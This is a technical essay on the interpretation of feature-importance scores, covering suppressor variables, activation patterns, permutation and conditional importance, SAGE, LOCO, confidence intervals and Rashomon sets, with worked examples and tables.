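A good linear classifier uses the upper-right patch to estimate how much of the upper-left patch is distractor. No pixel in the right half is associated with the class, so any importance assigned there counts as an error.

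Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a pixel with class signal above one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, the classifiers almost always predicted the class correctly, but LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while FIRM and activation patterns came close to 1. SHAP was run with its option for correlated features, so the problem is not limited to interventional values. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the lower-left patch, which contained signal but no distractor, than to the upper-right patch, which contained distractor but no signal.

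The winning methods measure how each feature varies with the model's output. For a nearly perfect classifier, this is almost the same as measuring how each feature varies with the class, and the benchmark defines the right answer by that relationship. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the other methods lack the property, but weaker evidence that the winning methods explain models well.

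### Why one Shapley calculation gives zero and another gives a quarter

The theoretical paper also reports that the suppressor gets zero from a Shapley value that divides up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. This is surprising because the usual way of doing this gives the suppressor ¼ in the sensor example. The best model explains none of the variance with $X_2$ alone, half with $X_1$ alone, and all of it with both. So $X_2$ contributes 0 if it is added first and ½ if it is added second, which averages to ¼, and $X_1$ gets the other ¾.

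The difference comes from how Wilming and colleagues define $R^2$ for a subset of the features. They start from an identity for linear regression with standardised variables,

$$R^2 = \sum_j w_j r_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $r_j$ is its correlation with the target. In the sensor example, the standardised weights are $\sqrt2$ and −1, and the correlations are $1/\sqrt2$ and 0, so the sum is 1, as it should be. For a subset, they keep the weights of the full model and add up only the terms for the features in the subset. This gives $X_1$ alone a value of 1 and $X_2$ alone a value of 0, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

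But no model can explain all the variance with $X_1$ alone. A model refitted on $X_1$ explains half. The original model, with $X_2$ fixed at its mean, predicts $Y + D$, which is no more accurate than always guessing the mean of $Y$. The value of 1 is therefore not the accuracy of any model that lacks $X_2$. With these definitions, a feature's Shapley value is $w_j r_j$, which is zero for any feature uncorrelated with the target, however much it improves prediction.

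The paper also considers refitting a model for each subset, which makes the suppressor's score negative rather than zero. With noise like that in the sensor example, the formula gives about −0.10. A real $R^2$ cannot fall when a refitted model gains a feature, so the negative score comes from how the paper scales the weights. The identity holds only for least-squares weights, but the paper rescales the classifier's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This doesn't change which class the model picks, but it does change the sum. With least-squares weights throughout, the suppressor's score is ¼ again.

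The result of zero is therefore correct for the paper's own formula, but not for Shapley importance defined as a share of the best achievable accuracy. Haufe and colleagues now list Shapley values among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, and note that this may depend on the value function.

### Is it wrong to call a suppressor important?

The second sensor is important in one valid sense. If a hospital stopped recording the interference because it is unrelated to the brain signal, the best possible predictions would lose half their accuracy. That loss is the sensor's unique importance, and it is a fact about the population, not a flaw in the model. The model's output also changes when someone enters a different value for $X_2$. A score above zero is therefore correct whether it measures the sensor's unique importance or the model's response to $X_2$.

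One of Haufe and colleagues' own examples supports this objection. They describe a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so they can remove the rest. The statistical association property is a defect for this purpose, because a method that has it would have to give $X_2$ no importance, and the developer would then remove a feature the model depends on.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model's output can be useful, for example when debugging, but reply that people can draw false conclusions from the scores. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, although the disease it indicates is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Another clinician,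 who knows that it isn't, may decide that the model is unreliable.

The same misunderstanding could mislead a fairness review. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features. Deleting the attribute could then make the predictions depend on it, as would happen in the sensor example if $D$ stood for a protected attribute. The full model's output is $Y$, which is independent of $D$. Without $X_2$, the best model is $X_1/2$, and its output has a correlation of 0.71 with $D$.

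These examples are plausible, but experiments on users are needed to show how often people make such mistakes. Wilming and colleagues say they believe people typically assume that "important" implies an association. They also say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Their argument is convincing against charts that call a feature important without saying what it is important for. It is not a reason to reject the suppressor's score when someone has asked what the model depends on, or how much worse its predictions would be if a measurement were no longer taken.

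### Features that matter only in combination

The property is defined for one feature at a time, so it does not account for interactions between features. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin alone is associated with the target, so a method with the property must give both coins zero attribution, as it would a suppressor, even though the two coins together determine the target.

The benchmark paper acknowledges that features and target can be structurally related without being statistically associated, but describes such cases as rather irrelevant in practice. That is hard to reconcile with one use Haufe and colleagues have in mind, discovering that a disease depends on a complex interaction between genes. If none of the genes is associated with the disease on its own, a method with the property cannot find any of them.

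The group's first benchmark for non-linear data had to deal with this problem. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. They set four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
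- In another task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

The background was plain noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes the noise beside a shape similar to the noise underneath it. The pixels beside the shape then act as suppressors, because a model can use them to estimate the noise underneath.

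In the exclusive-or task, each pixel of a shape is equally likely to be brighter or darker in both classes, so on its own it is independent of the class. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as important because their rule also includes features that are related to the target by construction. This choice is sensible but departs from the statistical association property. They describe their set of important pixels as equivalent to the set that property would give, but the two sets differ for this task.

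They tested sixteen attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random scores or simple edge detectors, neither of which uses the model. Explanations could also differ vastly between kinds of model, even for the same task. A later study by the group, in 2026, used images with planted watermarks.

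### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014 along with their warning. A linear model's weights describe how to extract the signal from the sensors. An activation pattern describes the opposite direction, which is how strongly the extracted signal shows up at each sensor. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

$$a = \Sigma_X w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X)).$$

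In the sensor example, $X_1$ has variance 2, $X_2$ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The pattern is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ for $X_1$ and $1 - 1 = 0$ for $X_2$.

The suppressor's pattern is zero only if the model removes the interference completely. Suppose a penalty on large weights produces the model $X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2$ instead. Its output is $Y + \tfrac12 D$, which still contains some interference, so the suppressor's pattern is ½. Ordinary least squares avoids this problem because its errors are uncorrelated with every feature in the model, so each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the target.

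An activation pattern also gives nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use. In the opening example, where a sparse model uses $X_1$ and ignores its noisy copy, both features have a covariance of 1 with the output and get the same score. Because a pattern measures only how features covary with the output, it cannot show which inputs the model needs to produce that output.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, introduced in 2018, extend the idea to neural networks by estimating patterns for each unit and passing them back through the layers. Both did well in the linear benchmark, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps these methods produced for a single image closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image, so the statistics of the training data seemed to dominate the explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues note that both methods have also shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS.

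### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to explain single cases from non-linear models. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model near the case, for instance with LIME, and record its weights $w$.
2. Compute the approximation's output, $\tilde y = w^\top x$, for real training examples, and give more weight to examples close to the case.
3. Score each feature by how it varies with that output:

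$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when few examples are nearby. The method uses the approximation's output instead of the real target because, according to Gjølbye and colleagues, using the target would explain the task and not the model.

One example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and interference $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best model multiplies $x_1 - x_3$ by $x_2 + x_3$. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient of this product is −1 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_3$, so the suppressor $x_3$ appears to matter most. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero because the contributions to its covariance with the output are proportional to −1, −1 and 2, which cancel.

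However, this derivation uses covariances from the whole population, while the method gives more weight to examples near the case. In the sensor example, weighting each example by $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2)$ and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives scores of ⅔ for $X_1$ and −⅓ for the suppressor. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the two scores approach equal size, like the original weights. A wider neighbourhood brings the suppressor's score back towards zero but makes the explanation less specific to the case.

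On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the exclusive-or task. It also did well when the shapes could move and rotate, although edge detectors matched or beat it when the noise was smoothed. The comparison favoured PatternLocal somewhat because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and plain gradients had none. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned these settings on a separate set of images by comparing each method's explanations with the correct answers, which are not available in real applications.

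Gjølbye and colleagues' second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, where the class depended on whether the lesions had regular or irregular shapes. 97 per cent of PatternLocal's total importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 89 per cent for Integrated Gradients. They suspect that many small scores inflated PatternLocal's error. When they counted only regions with a score above 0.9, its importance was closest to the lesions. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble each case and are aligned with it, which is realistic for standardised scans but less so for everyday photographs.

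Wilming and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of testing separately whether each feature is associated with the target, then keeping only the associated features that an ordinary attribution method also scores highly. With permutation importance, this would exclude the suppressor, which has no association with the target, and the noisy copy, which the model doesn't use. It would also exclude both coins in the exclusive-or case, unless the analyst tested them together.

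## When importance in a model supports a conclusion about the data

A model's importance scores are informative about the data under some conditions, most clearly when the model is the best possible predictor. Wilming and colleagues suggest testing each feature's association with the target separately, which treats the scores as uninformative.

### Averaging the best predictor

Under squared loss, the best predictor is $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Observational methods handle missing features by averaging the model's output over all cases that share the known values. For $f^*$, this gives

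$$\mathbb{E}[f^*(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The last step follows from the tower rule, by which averaging within small groups and then across them gives the same result as averaging everyone at once. The right-hand side does not contain the model, so the observational Shapley values of $f^*$ divide up the difference between the target's mean for cases like $x$ and its mean in the population. They therefore describe the target as well as the model's output.

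Freiesleben and colleagues apply this to Laura's question about language and mathematics. If her network is the best predictor, its average prediction for all pupils with a Portuguese grade of 12 is the mean maths grade of those pupils.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, extend the result from a model's output to its accuracy. Their method, SAGE, starts from

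$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_\varnothing)] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_S(X_S))], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average output. This is the fall in one model's loss when it has the features in $S$. For the best predictor it equals $v(S)$, the predictive value of $S$ in the population, with no need to train a new model for each set.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The best predictor is then the whole distribution $p(y \mid x)$, which averages to $p(y \mid x_S)$. Its expected loss is the entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X_S$ is known. The gain from adding feature $i$ is therefore

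$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S).$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the feature and the target. It is zero exactly when $X_i$ and $Y$ are independent given $X_S$. In the exclusive-or example, the first coin adds 0 bits of information about $Y$ and the second adds 1 bit. Under squared loss, the gain is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S, X_i] \mid X_S)]$, which measures only how much $X_i$ changes the target's mean.

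The argument doesn't work for every loss. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the best predictor is the median under absolute error and the most likely class under the plain error rate. Neither can be averaged in this way. Suppose three equally large groups of patients have disease risks of 60, 60 and 10 per cent. A classifier that outputs the likelier class will label two-thirds of the patients ill, but only 43 per cent of all the patients are ill.

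### When the model is only close to the best

Nobody has the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that averaging is a continuous operation, so a model close to the best one gives an answer close to the right one. Under squared loss, the formulas above show how close. Let $\delta_S$ be the mean squared gap between $f_S(X_S)$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$. Then

$$v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] - \bigl(\delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \delta_S\bigr).$$

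Averaging over a feature can shrink the gap but never widen it, so the last bracket is never negative. It also never exceeds the model's excess risk, which is its expected loss minus that of the best predictor. An imperfect model therefore cannot overstate what a feature adds, and can understate it by at most the excess risk. If the averaging is observational and accurate, a positive SAGE score is good evidence of a real association even if the model is poor. The same holds for cross-entropy loss.

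A negative score does not guarantee that a feature is associated with the target. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = x_1$ for a target that is independent of every feature. If the variables are standard normal, using $X_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 2, so $X_1$ scores −1 although it is unrelated to the target. A score of zero is only weak evidence that a feature and the target are unrelated, because the model may have failed to learn a relationship that exists.

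The excess risk is also unknown in practice. The random forest for the bike-sharing data explained 90 per cent of the variance in daily rentals, and a better model might explain much of the remaining 10 per cent or none of it. The averaging adds its own error because it requires sampling from conditional distributions, and *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) notes that a way to do this may not be readily available.

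Laura's analysis has both kinds of error. She treats the Portuguese grade as noisy because pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently. To reflect this, she adds six copies of the data with that grade shifted by up to three points in either direction. Her confidence intervals for the averaged predictions are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the averaging. The intervals that include model error depend on the assumption that the learner's predictions, averaged over many training sets, match those of the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption.

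### Permutation, conditional and relative importance

Permutation feature importance (PFI) replaces each case's value of feature $X_j$ with a value $\tilde X_j$ from any case in the data. It then runs the model on the altered cases, instead of averaging its predictions, and measures how much the loss rises. Conditional feature importance (CFI) and relative feature importance (RFI) differ from PFI only in where $\tilde X_j$ comes from. CFI draws it from the distribution of $X_j$ given all the other features, so a tall person gets the weight of another tall person. RFI draws it from the distribution of $X_j$ given a chosen set of features $G$.

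PFI can be misleading even when the model is optimal. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $Y$ and $X_1$ are independent standard normal variables, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. Its output is always 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its expected squared error is 1. After shuffling, $\tilde X_1$ no longer matches $X_2$, and the error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.$$

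$X_1$ therefore has a PFI of 2, although it is independent of the target. The model is optimal only when the two copies agree, and shuffling creates cases where they don't. The CFI of $X_1$ is correctly zero, because $X_1$ can only take its original value given $X_2$.

A non-zero PFI implies that $X_j$ is associated with $Y$ if $X_j$ is independent of the other features among cases with the same value of $Y$. Independence across the whole population is not enough. The two coins in the exclusive-or example are independent, but once $Y$ is known, either coin determines the other. Shuffling one coin ruins a perfect model's predictions, so the coin has a positive PFI even though it carries no information about $Y$ on its own.

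A non-zero CFI implies that $X_j$ is associated with $Y$ given all the other features, whatever the model. If $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$ once the others are known, replacing it with a fresh draw given the others leaves the joint distribution of features and target unchanged, so every model's expected loss stays the same. The analyst needs to draw from the correct conditional distribution. A common method is to predict $X_j$ from the other features and add the prediction error from another case. This works if the errors are independent of the other features, as they are in normally distributed data.

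A feature's CFI can be larger than its unique importance. In the opening example, where the target equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$, the CFI of $X_1$ is 0.18, but its unique importance is 0.09. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that CFI is twice the unique importance whenever the loss is squared error, the model is accurate and the noise in the target is independent of the features. The score doubles because the original value and its replacement both vary around what the other features predict. To estimate unique importance, an analyst can halve the score or average the model's predictions over many replacements for each case before calculating the loss. With $n$ replacements, the score is $1 + 1/n$ times the unique importance.

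A non-zero RFI score shows that $X_j$ is associated with $Y$ given $G$ only if $X_j$ is independent of the features outside $G$ once $G$ and $Y$ are known. RFI can also miss useful features. In the earlier example, the target is $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$ and $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$. The best model multiplies $Z$ by $W$ and ignores $Q$, so altering $Q$ never changes its output, and the RFI of $Q$ is zero for every $G$. Yet if only $W$ is known, adding $Q$ raises the predictive value from 0 to 0.81 when $Q$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$. Observational SAGE detects this gain because averaging the model's output over $Z$ given $W$ and $Q$ makes the prediction depend on $Q$.

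### SAGE with both kinds of averaging

With observational averaging and the best predictor, $v_f(\{j\})$ is the stand-alone importance of feature $j$. The difference $v_f(G \cup \{j\}) - v_f(G)$ is what $j$ adds to a chosen set $G$. If $G$ contains all the other features, that difference is the unique importance of $j$. The SAGE value of $j$ averages these gains over all orders of adding the features, so it is the Shapley importance of $j$.

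Interventional averaging fills in the missing features from the whole population and breaks this link. In the earlier two-sensor example, $X_1$ records a brain signal $Y$ plus interference $D$, $X_2$ records only $D$, and the perfect model is $X_1 - X_2$. When only $X_1$ is known, the interventional average is $X_1$. Its squared error is 1, the same as a constant guess's, so $X_1$ appears to have no value on its own, although it explains half the variance of $Y$. When only $X_2$ is known, the average is $-X_2$, which is worse than a constant guess, so $X_2$ gets a value of −1.

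| Quantity | Averaging | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (interference only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature alone | Observational | ½ | 0 |
| | Interventional | 0 | −1 |
| SAGE value | Observational | ¾ | ¼ |
| | Interventional | 1 | 0 |

For a linear model fitted by least squares, the interventional SAGE value is the feature's weight times its covariance with the target, which explains the zero for $X_2$. Ewald and colleagues say they cannot give clear guidance on what interventional SAGE values imply about associations in general. Covert and colleagues used interventional averaging as an approximation in their own experiments, and they acknowledge that the scores then align less with each feature's information about the target and more with how the model works.

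A nonzero observational SAGE value, even an exact one, shows only that the feature is associated with the target given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, consider this a serious defect. They simulated two features, $X_0$ and $X_1$, with a correlation of 0.6, and made the target proportional to $X_0$ alone. SAGE still gave $X_1$ some importance, and its share is 18 per cent when calculated exactly.

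They propose instead that a feature should score zero if and only if it is independent of the target given all the other features. This rule suits a search for the smallest set of features that predicts as well as the full set, but not a search for everything related to a disease, because redundant features score zero. It also requires that no feature be an exact function of the others.

### Leaving a feature out, or leaving only one in

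Refitting methods train new models and don't need conditional distributions. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a second model, $f_{-j}$, without feature $j$. Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) trains a model $f_j$ on feature $j$ alone and compares it with the best constant guess, $c$:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))],$$

$$\mathrm{LOCI}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, c)] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_j(X_j))].$$

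If each model is the best possible for its features, LOCO equals the unique importance of feature $j$ and LOCI equals its stand-alone importance. An analyst can also compare models trained on a chosen set $G$ with and without $j$. Burk and colleagues consider LOCI rarely useful in practice because simpler tests can show whether two variables are associated.

LOCO can go wrong in a way that observational SAGE cannot. Under squared loss, Zhao and Williamson show that the LOCO score of two fitted models differs from the true unique importance by exactly

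$$\lVert f_{-j} - f^*_{-j} \rVert^2 - \lVert f - f^* \rVert^2,$$

where $f^*_{-j}$ is the best predictor without $j$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the mean squared gap over the population. The score is right if the two models are equally far from their respective ideals. Suppose the feature is useless, the full model has a gap of 0.03 and the refitted model happens to have a gap of 0.05. LOCO is then 0.02, although the feature adds nothing. If the gaps were the other way round, LOCO would be −0.02.

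### What each score implies

The table summarizes the results of Ewald and colleagues. "Best model" means the best predictor under squared or cross-entropy loss. For methods that refit the model, the term also covers the refitted models. The last column applies only to the best model under cross-entropy loss.

| Score | Association with $Y$ | A non-zero score shows it if | A zero score rules it out if also |
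|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Alone | $X_j$ is independent of the other features given $Y$ | $X_j$ is independent of the other features, both overall and given $Y$ |
| Interventional SAGE, $v_f(\{j\})$ | Alone | Best model, and $X_j$ is independent of the other features | $X_j$ is independent of the other features |
| Observational SAGE, $v_f(\{j\})$ | Alone | Best model | – |
| LOCI | Alone | Best model | – |
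| CFI | Given all others | Always | – |
| LOCO, or observational SAGE gain over all others | Given all others | Best model | – |
| RFI | Given $G$ | $X_j$ is independent of the remaining features given $G$ and $Y$ | $X_j$ is independent of the remaining features given $G$, with and without $Y$ |
| Observational SAGE gain over $G$, or refitting on $G$ with and without $j$ | Given $G$ | Best model | – |
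| Observational SAGE value | Given at least one set | Best model | – |

Zero scores are less informative under squared loss because a feature can affect the spread of the target without affecting its mean. Reyero Lobo and colleagues identify a common assumption that removes this problem when testing for association given all the other features. If $Y = f^*(X) + \varepsilon$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the features, then the distribution of $Y$ depends on the features only through its mean, so a LOCO score of zero from the best models rules out such an association. The assumption doesn't help with stand-alone scores. In $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, the LOCI score of $Z$ is zero under squared loss, yet $Z$ is associated with $Y$ because values of $Z$ further from zero make extreme values of $Y$ more likely.

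### An accurate model with two irrelevant features

Ewald and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with five features. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are independent standard normal variables. $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.001, and $X_4$ is a looser copy of $X_3$, with noise of 0.1. The target is

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5 + \varepsilon.$$

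They used 7,000 of the 10,000 cases to train a random forest and a linear model with all pairwise interactions. The linear model explained 99.66 per cent of the variance in the test data. Its mean squared error was 0.0103, close to the minimum of 0.01 set by the noise.

Yet the model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, and PFI gave importance to both features, which have no connection to the target. In the real data, the two halves of the term cancel almost completely, so the term adds only about 0.0000001 to the squared error. Shuffling $X_1$ destroys the cancellation and raises the error by about 0.26. Checking accuracy on ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem. More data would not easily fix it either. With copies this close, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly $100/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.2 for 7,000 cases, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100 million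 cases.

PFI also missed $X_3$, which predicts the target well on its own, presumably because the model relied on $X_4$ instead. LOCI and observational SAGE with one feature at a time correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$. Interventional SAGE gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ negative scores in the linear model.

CFI, LOCO and the observational SAGE gain over all other features picked out only $X_5$. Ewald and colleagues count this as the correct answer, but by their own formula $X_4$ also adds information when the others are known, because $X_3$ does not determine $X_4$ exactly. The unique importance of $X_4$ is about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for $X_5$. On a chart scaled to the largest score, a feature that the best predictor needs may therefore appear to have zero importance.

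### Two rankings of the same bike-rental features

On the bike-sharing data, PFI and LOCO ranked the features differently for the same random forest. Temperature, season and month overlap heavily, which is enough to make the methods disagree. PFI shuffles temperature, so some July days get January temperatures, and the forest's predictions get worse because it relies on temperature. LOCO retrains the forest without temperature, and accuracy falls less because month provides much of the same information. The rankings can both be right because PFI measures how much this forest relies on a feature, while LOCO measures what the feature adds that the others cannot replace.

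Ewald and colleagues conclude from the LOCO scores that the weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are all associated with rentals given the other features. They add that the five features ranked highest by PFI tend to share information with others, or may not be associated with rentals at all. The LOCO conclusion is plausible but stronger than their own table allows, since the table requires the best model both with and without each feature. They used a random forest with default settings on 731 days, and a small positive LOCO score could come from chance variation in training.

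### Confidence intervals and tests

To rule out chance, an analyst needs a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, for the importance scores. The analyst should first calculate the scores on data the model did not see in training, because otherwise pure noise features can appear important. They should then decide whether the interval is meant to cover a feature's importance to one fitted model or its importance in the population.

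Zhao and Williamson give conditions under which the same interval is valid for a feature's importance to a set of models and for its unique importance in the population. They study a version of LOCO that trains many small models on minipatches, which are random subsets of the cases and features. To predict a case without feature $j$, it averages the predictions of the models trained on neither that case nor that feature, so no refitting is needed. The resulting interval is for the importance of $j$ to this particular collection of models. It is also valid for unique importance in the population if the predictions with and without $j$ each approach the best possible predictions from the features available to them faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, and some technical conditions hold.

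The rate is $n^{-1/4}$ because the error in LOCO depends on the squares of the models' gaps from the ideal. With 10,000 cases, chance variation in an average is about $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, and models with a typical gap of 0.1 would add an error of about the same size, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the gaps shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their squares eventually become negligible next to the chance variation. This applies to large samples, and Zhao and Williamson stress that the intervals need not agree in small ones. In their HIV data, the minipatch method and a method designed for population importance both ranked the same three biologically relevant groups of features near the top.

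*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) extends the minipatch approach. In its simulations, its intervals for the weakest real feature often excluded zero, while those from a data-splitting method often included it. The paper notes that its tests concern the predictive model, but that practitioners may use them as proxies for importance in the data-generating process. Whether that is safe depends on how close the models are to the best predictor.

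Zhao and Williamson's theorem excludes features with exactly zero importance, which are the ones a scientist most needs to test for. If a feature adds nothing, the best predictors with and without it are identical, so the difference in their losses is zero for every case. The usual confidence interval relies on the spread of those differences, which is then also zero. One remedy is to measure the two losses on separate halves of the data, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues found in simulations that this had little power to detect real effects. Another is to widen every interval by a fixed amount divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is safe but can also hide real effects.

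They recommend CFI with a Wilcoxon test, which compares the model's losses on the original and altered cases without assuming a normal distribution. If a feature adds nothing given the others, the probability of a false alarm at any sample size is at most the chosen level, such as 5 per cent, plus the distance between the estimated and true distributions of that feature given the others. They tried the method on breast cancer data with an added artificial feature, a noisy function of the real ones. The widened intervals identified no features, while the Wilcoxon test identified some and controlled false alarms.

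CFI has another advantage, which they call double robustness. Its score for an irrelevant feature approaches zero if the replacement values come from the right distribution *or* if the model learns to ignore the feature. LOCO's score approaches zero only if the errors of two separately trained models cancel. In linear models with normally distributed data, CFI's bias for an irrelevant feature shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, while LOCO's shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. However, the five-feature simulation shows that an accurate model may be very slow to learn to ignore an irrelevant feature that has a near-copy, so relying on the model alone is unwise.

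Researchers have made less progress on other scores. *iLOCO* (2025) extends the minipatch intervals to pairs of features that work together, as in the exclusive-or. For SAGE, Covert and colleagues give intervals based on how much the estimates vary as the algorithm samples different feature orders. Burk and colleagues left the SAGE intervals out of their software's inference tools because it is unclear how often those intervals contain the true value.

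Testing many features also produces false alarms. If 1,000 irrelevant genes are each tested at the 5 per cent level, about 50 will look important by chance. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features declared important, in exploratory studies, and limiting the chance of even one false alarm in confirmatory studies. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) presents a way to control the false discovery rate using population-level importance scores like those Zhao and Williamson study.

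## Equally accurate models that rely on different features

A score can describe one model perfectly and still mislead readers about the data, because another model may predict just as well from different features. In this example, the features are again the redundant pair, two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and the target is their average plus independent noise with variance 1. The table compares three linear models.

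| Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Expected squared error | Permutation importance of $X_1$ | Permutation importance of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.05 | 1.9 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model's scores suggest that only $X_1$ matters, and the second's that only $X_2$ does. With 100 test cases, the standard error of the difference between errors of 1.05 and 1.00 is about 0.045, so an analyst could easily choose any of the three models. A large enough sample would favour the third model, but if the features were exact duplicates, all three would have the same error in every sample.

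Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ that predict almost as well as a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \bigl\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))] \le \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_{\text{ref}}(X))] + \varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

In the example, let $\mathcal{F}$ be all linear models of the two features, let the reference be the third model, and let the tolerance $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. The Rashomon set is then a long, thin ellipse of weights, with the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) at its two ends. The sum of the two weights must be within 0.23 of 1, but their difference can be anything from −1 to 1.

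*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks the features in real data sets by how much prediction worsens without each one, first using only the best decision tree and then using the best 10,000. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the two rankings, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, but 0.02 on the anneal data set and −0.22 on the bank data set. The ranking from the best 100 trees was much closer to the ranking from the best 10,000, with a $\tau$ of 0.59 on anneal and 0.64 on bank.

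### The range of reliance across good models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in the Rashomon set, a range it calls model class reliance. In the example, a model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives $X_1$ a permutation importance of $2w_1(0.95 - 0.9w_2)$. Over the whole ellipse, this importance ranges from about 0 to 1.9, and the range for $X_2$ is the same.

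Nobody can check every model in an infinite class one by one, so Fisher and colleagues search for the ends of the range. Let $e$ be a model's error on the intact data and $e'$ its error after shuffling the feature. They measure reliance by the ratio $e'/e$, where 1 means no reliance. Choose a number $\gamma \ge 0$ and let $h$ be the smallest value of $\gamma e + e'$ in the class. Then every model whose error is at most $e_{\max}$ satisfies

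$$\frac{e'}{e} \;\ge\; \frac{h}{e} - \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{h}{e_{\max}} - \gamma.$$

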